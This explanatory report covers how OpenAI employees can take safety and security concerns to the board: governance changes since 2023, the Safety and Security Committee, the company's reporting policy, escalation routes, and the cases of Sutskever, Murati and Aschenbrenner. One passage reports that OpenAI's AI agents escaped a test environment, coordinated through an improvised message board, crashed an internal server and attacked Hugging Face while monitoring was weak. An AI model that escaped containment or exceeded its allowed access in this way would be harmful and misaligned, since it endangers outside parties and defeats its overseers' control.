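# How OpenAI employees can raise safety and security concerns with the company's board

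## OpenAI's board and the routes by which a concern can reach it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It now consists of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business the charity controls, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The charity and the business each have a board of directors. A board oversees management, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can also stop the release of a model it thinks unsafe.

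OpenAI's directors do not run the company day to day, and several run other companies. They learn about a model's behaviour, or a weakness in the company's security, mostly from managers. That works badly when the managers are mistaken, rushed, or themselves the problem. In those cases, an employee may know something the directors need to know and have good reason not to rely on a manager to pass it on.

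Large companies' standard remedy for this is internal audit. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes it through the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who make the product, the second is specialists who help and challenge them, and the third is internal auditors, who are independent of senior management and report to the board. Schuett argues that such auditors would give directors of AI companies a more accurate picture of the risks and could take reports from whistleblowers, though senior management can capture an audit team too.

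Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why this matters. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) draws on e-mails in which two employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

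Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, has compiled a timeline. In May, a team noticed that agents were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. It disclosed the attack on 21 July. The coalition could not establish whether the directors responsible for safety had heard of the earlier failures.

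### The board since 2023

In the autumn of 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Three worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). On 17 November Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them and that this hindered them in doing their job.

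Altman returned within a week, and the board's membership changed over the following months. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat. New directors included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

That board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. OpenAI (2024) announced that Taylor would lead it, that D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman would be the other members, and that it could only make recommendations to the full board. An employee who took a safety concern about one of Altman's decisions to the committee would therefore have been taking it to a group that included him. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August.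 In September, Altman and Taylor left the committee and Kolter became chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the SSC also gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The last big change came in October 2025, when OpenAI's recapitalization turned its for-profit arm into the present PBC. California Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object, on terms recorded in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under those terms, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit Foundation. It has approval rights over the PBC's safety and security decisions, and it can halt a release even when the PBC's own risk thresholds would allow it. The SSC's chair cannot be a director of the PBC but can attend all of its board meetings. The committee that handles audit and risk belongs to the PBC, so the two committees most likely to hear an employee's concern are in different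 legal entities. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, puts the number of Foundation directors at eleven. OpenAI's *Our structure* names eight: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Kolter, Nakasone, Seligman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi. Two bank CEOs, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The eleventh is Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) who worked at OpenAI until 2021. Nine of the eleven also sit on the board of the business, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend as non-voting observers.

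In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation also appointed Christiano to the SSC, which Kolter chairs. Altman is not on the committee, which has five members if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman still serve.

People disagree about how much a committee like this can do. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, also points out that the members are all part-time and that there is no public sign that they have staff. Kolter's testimony is decent evidence that the SSC acts on what it sees, but it isn't evidence about dangers that nobody brings to the committee. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not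 on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

### Three kinds of concern

OpenAI's rules do not treat all safety and security concerns alike, though the directors might want to hear about all of them. For example, an engineer might find that a colleague has falsified a test result, think that a launch everyone approved in good faith is reckless, or find that the company guards its models so poorly that an outsider could steal them.

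The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) issued in January defines Misconduct as conduct that violates a law, a regulation or company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. The falsified result is Misconduct because it breaches a law or rule. Investigators can gather documents, interview people and decide whether the result was falsified. If the allegation is serious enough, they may notify the Audit Committee.

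The reckless launch is a lawful decision that someone thinks is dangerous. It may break no rule, and sensible colleagues can have good reasons to disagree about it. Since January 2026, OpenAI has called this kind of complaint an AI Safety Concern, meaning a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The category overlaps a little with Misconduct, which includes intentional violations of a safety policy, while AI Safety Concerns include failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing and containing dangerous capabilities. The difference matters because the earlier policy, which OpenAI (2024) published in October of that year, sent complaints about launches to the teams responsible for the subject, so an employee could be complaining to the people who had made the decision.

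A security weakness fits neither category neatly. It could let an outsider steal models or data, or let a model escape, and it can exist without anyone having broken a rule. OpenAI's examples of security Misconduct are actions, such as bypassing access controls, so a weakness that nobody has fixed would have to count as an AI Safety Concern, if it counts as either. Reporting a weakness can also put the employee at risk, because describing it means handling sensitive information, and the policy lists mishandling restricted data and unauthorized disclosure as Misconduct. The employee could therefore end up under investigation.

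### Six routes

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority. OpenAI employees can try to do this in six ways, some of which reach the board only indirectly.

| Route | Who receives the report | Who can stop it on the way | Who learns the reporter's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management line | The employee's manager, then executives | Every manager it passes through | The manager, and anyone the manager tells |
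| Direct approach to a director | The director | Nobody before the director, who may then let it drop | The director, and anyone the director tells |
| Hotline run by company staff | The compliance department | Compliance, after consulting experts in the company | Nobody, if the report is anonymous and its contents give no clue |
| Board committee | The SSC or the Audit Committee | Compliance, if the report comes through the hotline; nobody, if the employee writes to the members | The members, if the employee signs |
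| Regulator | Officials of the agency | The agency, which need not tell the board anything | The agency, unless it accepts anonymous reports |
| The public | Journalists and readers, directors among them | An editor, or nobody if the employee publishes alone | Everyone, or only the journalist |

OpenAI prefers employees to raise AI Safety Concerns through management because judging them takes a lot of context. This is partly reasonable, since a colleague on the same project can settle many worries about a test in an afternoon. The policy also requires managers to escalate concerns promptly. But the concerns of the two employees in the Times report went no further than top executives. The management route also includes the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose name is easily confused with the SSC's. OpenAI (2025) describes the SAG as a cross-functional group that assesses risks and makes recommendations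 to the company's leadership, so a concern that goes no further than the SAG has not reached the board.

A direct approach means contacting one or more directors personally, outside any set procedure. This is the shortest route, but it gives the employee the least protection. The policy's examples of whom to contact do not include directors, although the list is not exhaustive and the policy does not forbid the approach. A director has no investigators and no fixed duty to keep the employee's name confidential, and the obvious people for the director to ask about the facts are the managers the employee bypassed.

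The hotline, OpenAI's Integrity Line, dates from April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance staff decide whether to pass an AI Safety Concern to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC, or whether the right people have already dealt with it. In Schuett's scheme, a compliance department would normally be part of the second line, which challenges the people who build the product but lacks an auditor's independence from management. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. Reporters cannot check this, so some employees have asked for verifiable anonymity, which would not require them to trust the company.

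The SSC gets its regular information from company leadership, which briefs it on the safety evaluations of major models, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. OpenAI's lists of contacts for employees include neither the SSC nor the Audit Committee, so under the policy both depend on what Compliance forwards. Staff can also write to either committee directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed the SSC and the SAG together in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, but OpenAI had already dismissed all three.

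Employees may go to a regulator without telling OpenAI first, and the policy promises them protection from retaliation. A report that the law also protects from retaliation is called a protected disclosure. Whether a report to a regulator reaches a director depends on the agency. California's attorney general is unusually well placed to raise one with the board, because the 2025 memorandum entitles that office to meet members of one of the Foundation board's committees twice a year. The office could then ask those directors about a concern that an employee had reported to the state.

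Going public reaches every director at once. It is also the riskiest route for an employee, because OpenAI counts leaks to the media as Misconduct and forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Open letters avoid some of this risk by making demands instead of revealing facts. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed one that called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among them.

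### Chronology

- Autumn 2023: Senior employees take warnings to individual directors in private.
- 17 November 2023: The board dismisses Altman, who returns within a week.
- April 2024: OpenAI introduces the Integrity Line.
- April 2024: OpenAI dismisses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had shared a security memo with board members.
- May 2024: Press reports reveal exit agreements, the contracts OpenAI asks departing staff to sign, with nondisparagement clauses (bans on criticising the company) tied to vested equity, the stake in the company they have already earned.
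- 28 May 2024: The board forms the SSC.
- 4 June 2024: Current and former employees of AI companies publish the Right to Warn letter; OpenAI's reply, in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), points to its hotline and the SSC.
- 1 July 2024: Whistleblowers write to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's contracts, a date that US Senator Grassley gives in a letter to the company.
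- 16 September 2024: OpenAI announces that the SSC will be independent, without Altman.
- October 2024: OpenAI publishes its Raising Concerns Policy.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces its recapitalization.
- 12 January 2026: OpenAI publishes a rewritten Raising Concerns Policy.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face.
- 9 September 2026: Christiano joins the Foundation's board and the SSC.
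- 29 September 2026: The New York Times reports the two employees' unheeded warnings.
- Week of 28 September 2026: OpenAI dismisses Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang; NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) carries the company's account, that they mishandled sensitive information, and their denials.
- 8 October 2026: The three publish their letter to the SSC and the SAG.

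## Going to directors in private: the warnings of autumn 2023

In the autumn of 2023, an OpenAI employee with doubts about Altman, the chief executive, had hardly anyone inside the company to tell. Managers ultimately reported to Altman, and OpenAI did not introduce its Integrity Line until April 2024. The remaining option was to go to a director personally.

Two executives, chief scientist Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati, took their concerns to directors in private. Sutskever and Toner, one of the directors who heard them, have both described this under oath. Two other warnings from November 2023 are much harder to verify. Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a project named Q*, and somebody published an unsigned letter to the board in the name of former employees.

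### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever was a director as well as an employee, so he could talk to the rest of the board without permission, but he waited a long time. In an October 2025 deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession.

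Toner testified that things began when Sutskever got in touch and expressed serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She and Sutskever had not had much contact that year. Sutskever then talked with all three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. After some of these talks, they asked him for evidence. As best he could recall, D'Angelo asked whether he had screenshots, though he thought the request might have come from all three.

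Sutskever answered with a 52-page memo. On the first page he wrote that Altman lied consistently, undermined his executives and set them against one another. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing e-mail because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. He did not send it to Brockman either, although Brockman chaired the board. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent that to directors.

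The sources differ slightly on how long this took. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) summarises his trial testimony as a year of collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition, he described thinking about Altman's removal for a year or more, and a request for screenshots that came only after the talks had started. He said both at the trial and in the deposition that directors had asked him for the document.

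The memo's route is well documented, because Sutskever described it under oath and the memo became an exhibit in the lawsuit. He had little financial reason to exaggerate Altman's faults in court, since by his own account he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. He did have a reason to defend his actions in 2023, but he was frank about the memo's weak points.

The memo's main weakness was that much of it was second-hand. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also included a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run. Murati had heard this from another executive and told Sutskever, who did not ask the executive about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to various people named in the memo, Sutskever replied that it hadn't occurred to him.

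One of these second-hand items was about safety. It concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed risky models before release. Sutskever wrote that Altman had misled Murati about what the company's lawyer thought, but Sutskever had not asked the lawyer. Two years later he still did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

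Even so, the accusation may well have been right. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Toner testified that the model came out without the review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an investigation by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, in which the lawyer denied giving the advice Altman attributed to him. But Hagey's findings were not published until 2025. In November 2023 the directors had Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's account of what she had told him.

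Sutskever suggested people for the directors to talk to, including his colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed up, and he did not recall discussing a follow-up with the other directors.

### Murati's material

Murati was an executive without a board seat, so her case is a bit closer to an ordinary employee's. She had first raised her concerns through management. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document in which she listed problems with Altman's management, such as constantly changing priorities. She apparently gave it to Altman himself.

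It is less certain what happened when Murati kept criticising Altman. In Hagey's account, as thezvi relays it, Altman began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, and continued until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. A section of Sutskever's memo on "subtle retaliation" against Murati seems to describe the same meetings. Sutskever had not spoken to the human resources executive who sat in on them, so his version does not independently confirm hers.

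Murati talked to the directors herself and gave Sutskever the screenshots that he put in his memo to them. Toner described the talks in a May 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said that two executives told the directors, mostly in October 2023, about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said that they could not trust him and that he would not change, and they sent screenshots and other documents. Toner did not name them in the interview. Field reports that Toner said at the trial that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

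Sutskever and Murati, both senior figures, made the same complaint, and their accounts corroborated each other to some extent. Sutskever reported experiences of his own. For example, he said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But the documents came largely from Murati, so the directors had less independent evidence than two complainants might suggest.

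The directors also had their own reasons for doubting Altman. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told them the joint safety body had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned it had approved only one. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reports. So I would guess that the executives' warnings mattered partly because they fitted what the directors had already seen.

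Murati herself has been more guarded. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, but she called her concerns "completely management related". According to reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, relayed in Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), Murati went further in 2023 and said that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can). The two descriptions can be reconciled, because it is both bad management and a safety problem if a chief executive gives people conflicting accounts of whether a model needs a safety review.

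OpenAI and Altman dispute Toner's version. Responding to the interview, Taylor, the new chair, said an outside review had found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Altman said he disagreed "very significantly" with her recollection. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review, quotes Taylor's reply and points out that Toner offered little beyond testimony. That criticism was fair in 2024, but Sutskever's deposition has since weakened it, at least on whether executives gave the directors documents.

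### The reported letter about Q*

A few days after Altman's dismissal, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board beforehand, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The report relied on two unnamed sources, according to *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023). They said that the letter concerned Q*, a secret project in which a model had solved grade-school mathematics problems, and that it had revived tensions over how fast Altman was commercialising the technology. One of the sources said Murati had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters.

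A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that Murati had only told staff what the media were reporting and had not commented on whether it was accurate. Both the claim and the denial come from unnamed people, and nobody has published the letter.

No director has publicly confirmed receiving a letter about Q*, though Toner has had several chances to bring it up. She testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal (Fortune, 2026), and described a pattern of behavior involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. This is decent evidence that such a letter did not decide the matter, but a researcher could still have written one. A letter addressed to "the board" could have gone to Brockman as its chair, or to a single director who did not pass it on.

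Some commentators treated the letter as established fact. *Alleged Internal Reporting at OpenAI Ushers in Opportunity for Employees* (Luskin, 2023) discusses it as a case of internal whistleblowing but relies on the same Reuters report, so it adds no new evidence that the letter existed.

It would be useful to know, because this is the only one of the four warnings that would have come from researchers worried about what a model could do. OpenAI would now class it as an AI Safety Concern. The independent directors would also have found it hard to assess. They could read screenshots of an executive's messages, but they would have needed a researcher's help to judge whether success at grade-school mathematics was a step towards something dangerous. Sutskever could have helped, but he was also preparing a case against the chief executive.

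### The former employees' letter

On 21 November 2023, four days after the dismissal, Musk posted a link to a letter addressed to OpenAI's board and wrote that someone had just sent it to him. The writers said they were former OpenAI employees but did not give their names. They accused Altman and Brockman of deceit and manipulation. They asked the board to extend its planned investigation back to 2018, invite private statements from people who had left, and protect the identities of anyone who came forward.

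The text and Musk's post are documented, but nobody has shown publicly who wrote the text, how many writers there were, or whether they had worked at OpenAI. Musk was not neutral either, having fallen out with Altman years earlier. The accusations could still be true, but the directors were left with no one to question and no documents to examine.

The letter was also hardly private, since anyone could read it online. Former employees have less access to a company's directors than its executives do, and publishing a letter makes it likely that directors will see it. But by the time this one appeared, the directors had already fired Altman and were negotiating over his return. No director has said publicly that the letter affected what they did.

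### What the approach needed, and what it lacked

The warnings known to have reached directors came from people at the top of the company. Sutskever sat on the board. Murati ran much of the technical work and could expect directors to talk to her. A researcher a few levels down would have found it harder even to meet a director. Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, and Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time.

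Access to the board helped only if directors were willing to listen, and that depended on who the directors were. Sutskever waited for the board's membership to change. By Toner's account, Altman was trying to get her removed in late October over a paper she had co-written, while the independent directors were discussing whether to dismiss him. Sutskever had at one point told Altman that he supported her leaving. An employee who confides in a director therefore depends on that director staying on the board.

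The approach also had no rules for who should investigate, whom they should interview, or who should stand aside. As a result, Sutskever supplied the main written evidence against Altman and then cast one of the four votes to dismiss him. A company investigator in the same position would normally have to leave the decision to others.

There was also no reliable record. Sutskever sent the memo in a form designed to disappear, and the public knows its contents because lawyers had kept copies and Musk sued. If the directors had decided to do nothing, there might have been no way to establish later what Sutskever had told them.

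The directors protected Murati mostly by keeping quiet. In thezvi's summary of Hagey's account, they said little about their reasons after the dismissal partly to avoid exposing her as a source. Their silence also kept them from showing staff that the complaints came from the company's own leadership. They probably could not have explained themselves fully without revealing her role. Toner testified that Murati had seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had mattered. Robertson and colleagues report that Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

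### Whether it had to be secret

Toner defends the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected what it was considering. Sutskever had much the same fear. The directors therefore told almost no one in advance except their lawyers. Toner also said that staff were scared of going against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. If that is right, an open inquiry might have produced very little, because staff with the most to report would have been especially reluctant to speak.

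The argument against going to directors in private is that secrecy left them relying on material nobody had checked. According to OpenAI's summary, the outside review found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Both sides have a point. Fear of Altman's reaction was a good reason to keep the memo from him and Brockman while the directors collected evidence, but a weaker reason not to approach the witnesses Sutskever had suggested. Every extra conversation would have increased the risk of a leak, but the directors already had lawyers, who could have interviewed two or three people in confidence. The directors could also have put Altman on leave while someone checked the memo, and then heard his answer. That might have set off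 the same staff revolt, but the directors would have been able to say which accusations they had checked, and they would have relied less on Murati's screenshots.

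## The security memo sent to board members and its author's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner had far less standing than Sutskever or Murati. He was 22, had worked at OpenAI for less than a year, and belonged to the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. In 2023, by his account, he sent a couple of directors a memo about the company's poor security and received a formal warning for it. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

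Most of the details about Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal come from an interview he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. Critics of OpenAI usually describe the dismissal as retaliation, and they may be right, but OpenAI denies that the memo led to it.

### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner wrote the memo for people inside the company. He told Patel he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them has more or less copied the model. Algorithmic secrets are the methods a company uses to build its models, and knowing them could help a rival build its own.

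He first showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, and he said most of them found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, which he did not describe, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He did not name them or say which month he sent it, so they could have belonged to the board that dismissed Altman or to the one that followed.

Within days, he said, he learned that leadership was very unhappy with him for going to the board. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning for it. He said the HR person told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He admitted to Patel that he probably had not been at his most diplomatic.

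thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, called the charge of racism absurd. On his description of the memo it does seem absurd, but there is a more charitable possibility. Federal and California law stop OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. If Aschenbrenner had suggested treating Chinese colleagues as a risk, HR would have had a legitimate reason to object. Neither side has published the memo, so outsiders cannot tell whether he did.

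### The dismissal and the alleged leak

In the spring of 2024 a lawyer pulled Aschenbrenner aside for a chat that, he said, quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how secure AGI should be, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board and Altman were fighting in November 2023.

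The last question may have been a sensitive one. Most employees had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign, but Aschenbrenner had not. He told Patel he thought the directors probably should resign because they had lost the staff's trust, but that the letter should have called for an independent board to replace them.

After the interview, Aschenbrenner said, OpenAI talked to a couple of his colleagues, went through everything he had written or sent on its systems, and dismissed him. The Information first reported in April, citing one person with knowledge of the situation, that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It was not clear what either was alleged to have leaked. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

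Aschenbrenner says that he and others pressed OpenAI to identify the leak, and that it turned out to be a brainstorming document about safety and security measures on the path to AGI. He had written it a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team, and had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He told Patel that colleagues did this all the time. He had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document still linked to internal slides, but outsiders could not open the link.

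When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to one line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 but not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had publicly given the superalignment team a four-year planning horizon, which implied much the same date. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* makes the same point.

That answers the point about the date well, but doesn't quite cover the whole line. A public target for solving a research problem is a bit different from an internal document about when the company should expect AGI. The part about preparedness might also have revealed a gap in OpenAI's plans. Even so, if his description is accurate, it is hard to see what harm three researchers could have done with it.

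OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming during the investigation because he did not at first remember who had received the document. He answered that he had spent a day on it more than six months earlier and had shared it openly from his work account. Another complaint was about how he discussed policy with outsiders. OpenAI cited his conversations with a couple of external researchers, one at a think tank, about his view that AGI would become a government project.

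The complaint about his candour could be the most serious of these, since many employers would more readily forgive a careless disclosure than a misleading answer about it. But without a record of the interview, there is no way to tell whether he was being evasive or had forgotten.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI has said fairly little in public about the dismissal and did not respond when Transformer asked for comment. According to NDTV, it told Business Insider that the issues he raised internally and with the board were not the reason for his dismissal. In July 2024 its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

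These statements clearly deny that the memo led to his dismissal, but they don't mention the HR warning, the questions about loyalty, or what OpenAI told him when it dismissed him. The omission reveals little, because companies rarely discuss former employees' records in public and a detailed reply could have caused OpenAI trouble in court.

In Goldman's *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...* (2025), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with the memo's author at OpenAI, recalled that the author took responsibility for pushing a neglected proposal to watermark ChatGPT's output. Another former colleague, who is still a researcher at OpenAI, said he was willing to annoy senior people "to a degree I found alarming".

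Goldman also reports that Aschenbrenner allegedly told Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips used to train models) OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark at a holiday party, but Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny the exchange happened. The remark, if he made it, would make it more plausible that Aschenbrenner was careless with secrets, but Goldman says it had nothing to do with the dismissal, so it is not evidence of why OpenAI fired him.

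### The forum breach of early 2023

A month after the interview, the New York Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. They also thought that a private person, not a foreign state, was behind the hack, and did not inform the FBI.

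OpenAI told Jackson by e-mail that it had informed its board and employees about the 2023 hack of its internal forum and had fixed the underlying problem (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Neither OpenAI nor any director has said how much detail the board received.

By Aschenbrenner's and OpenAI's accounts, the forum breach happened too early to be the incident that led him to send his memo to the board. He told Patel that he had written the memo at OpenAI a few weeks before that incident. OpenAI said, in a fuller statement carried by CryptoSlate, that it had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before he joined. Many readers still took the breach to be the incident he meant. The Times encouraged that reading by reporting that he sent the memo after the breach and had alluded to the breach on a podcast.

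His account of his equity gives some support to OpenAI's dates. He told Patel that when he was dismissed in April 2024 he was just short of his "cliff", the date on which an employee first earns a share in the company. A cliff usually comes after a year, which would mean that he joined in about April 2023 or later, after the breach. According to a footnote in the published interview transcript, an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant. The footnote does not identify the item, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

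He was therefore probably talking about a different incident, which neither he nor OpenAI has publicly identified. If so, OpenAI's assurance that it told the board about the forum breach does not show that it also told them about this incident. The directors could have heard about it from managers, Aschenbrenner, or both.

The forum breach still supports part of the memo. Its author feared losing model weights and technical details, and the hacker obtained technical details but not weights. If a private individual could get that far, a foreign intelligence service probably could too.

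Saunders (2024), another former employee, testified to a US Senate committee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He was describing a risk from insiders, but a foreign government could recruit or blackmail one.

It was less obvious at the time that a theft would do much damage. Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not do huge harm to society. Aschenbrenner was more worried because he expected much more capable models within a few years.

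### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Aschenbrenner is the only source for the last four rows of this table. He is also the only source for OpenAI's reported view of the shared document, since the company has not publicly said what he leaked.

| Claim | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| He raised security concerns internally and with the board | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI gave leaking as its reason for dismissing him | Yes | Yes |
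| His security concerns contributed to the dismissal | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's security was badly inadequate | Yes | Disputes his description |
| The document he shared contained confidential information | No | Yes, according to him |
| HR warned him for sending the memo to directors | Yes | No specific reply |
| A lawyer asked about his and his team's loyalty | Yes | No specific reply |
| OpenAI told him that the memo had made the penalty heavier | Yes | No specific reply |
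| Directors pressed leadership about security | Apparently | No specific reply |

Later coverage has added little support for Aschenbrenner's version. Transformer and thezvi both worked from his interview with Patel, and thezvi said it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a few dozen former colleagues had called the news insane, but they were mostly judging what he had told them.

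### Which reason was decisive

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was getting "a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked about this, he explained that the company meant the warning he had already received over the memo. He does not say that OpenAI dismissed him for the memo alone.

On that account, the shared document was the offence and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier. OpenAI would have lacked its main charge against him without the document, but it would only have warned him if he had not sent the memo. The memo matters more to an employee who is thinking of writing to a director. If Aschenbrenner is right, going to the board meant that he could lose his job over a later minor mistake.

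OpenAI's denial might be compatible with this if the company distinguishes between his concerns and the way he raised them. That distinction would be reasonable if HR had warned him about offensive language, but close to meaningless if, as he says, HR warned him for sending the memo to directors.

The most useful evidence would be the text of the warning, followed by the notes of the dismissal meeting or the recommendation to dismiss him. If the warning appears in those documents as a reason, and it was for writing to directors, OpenAI's public denial would be misleading. If the warning doesn't appear in them, his account would look much weaker, although managers sometimes leave their real reasons out of written records.

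It would also help to know why the investigation began. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI found the document only when it searched his files. If so, the document could not have prompted the investigation. The memo might have prompted it, or his refusal to sign the staff letter, or a suspected leak that turned out to have nothing to do with him.

The questions he remembers point towards the first two explanations, because someone's opinion of government involvement in AGI is not much help in finding a leak. The question about November 2023 is more ambiguous, because a lot of inside information reached the press that month and an investigator looking for leaks could reasonably have asked about it.

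Comparing Aschenbrenner's case with those of his colleagues could also help. If other employees shared similar documents and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need another reason for treating him differently. He says such sharing was normal, but nobody has published examples.

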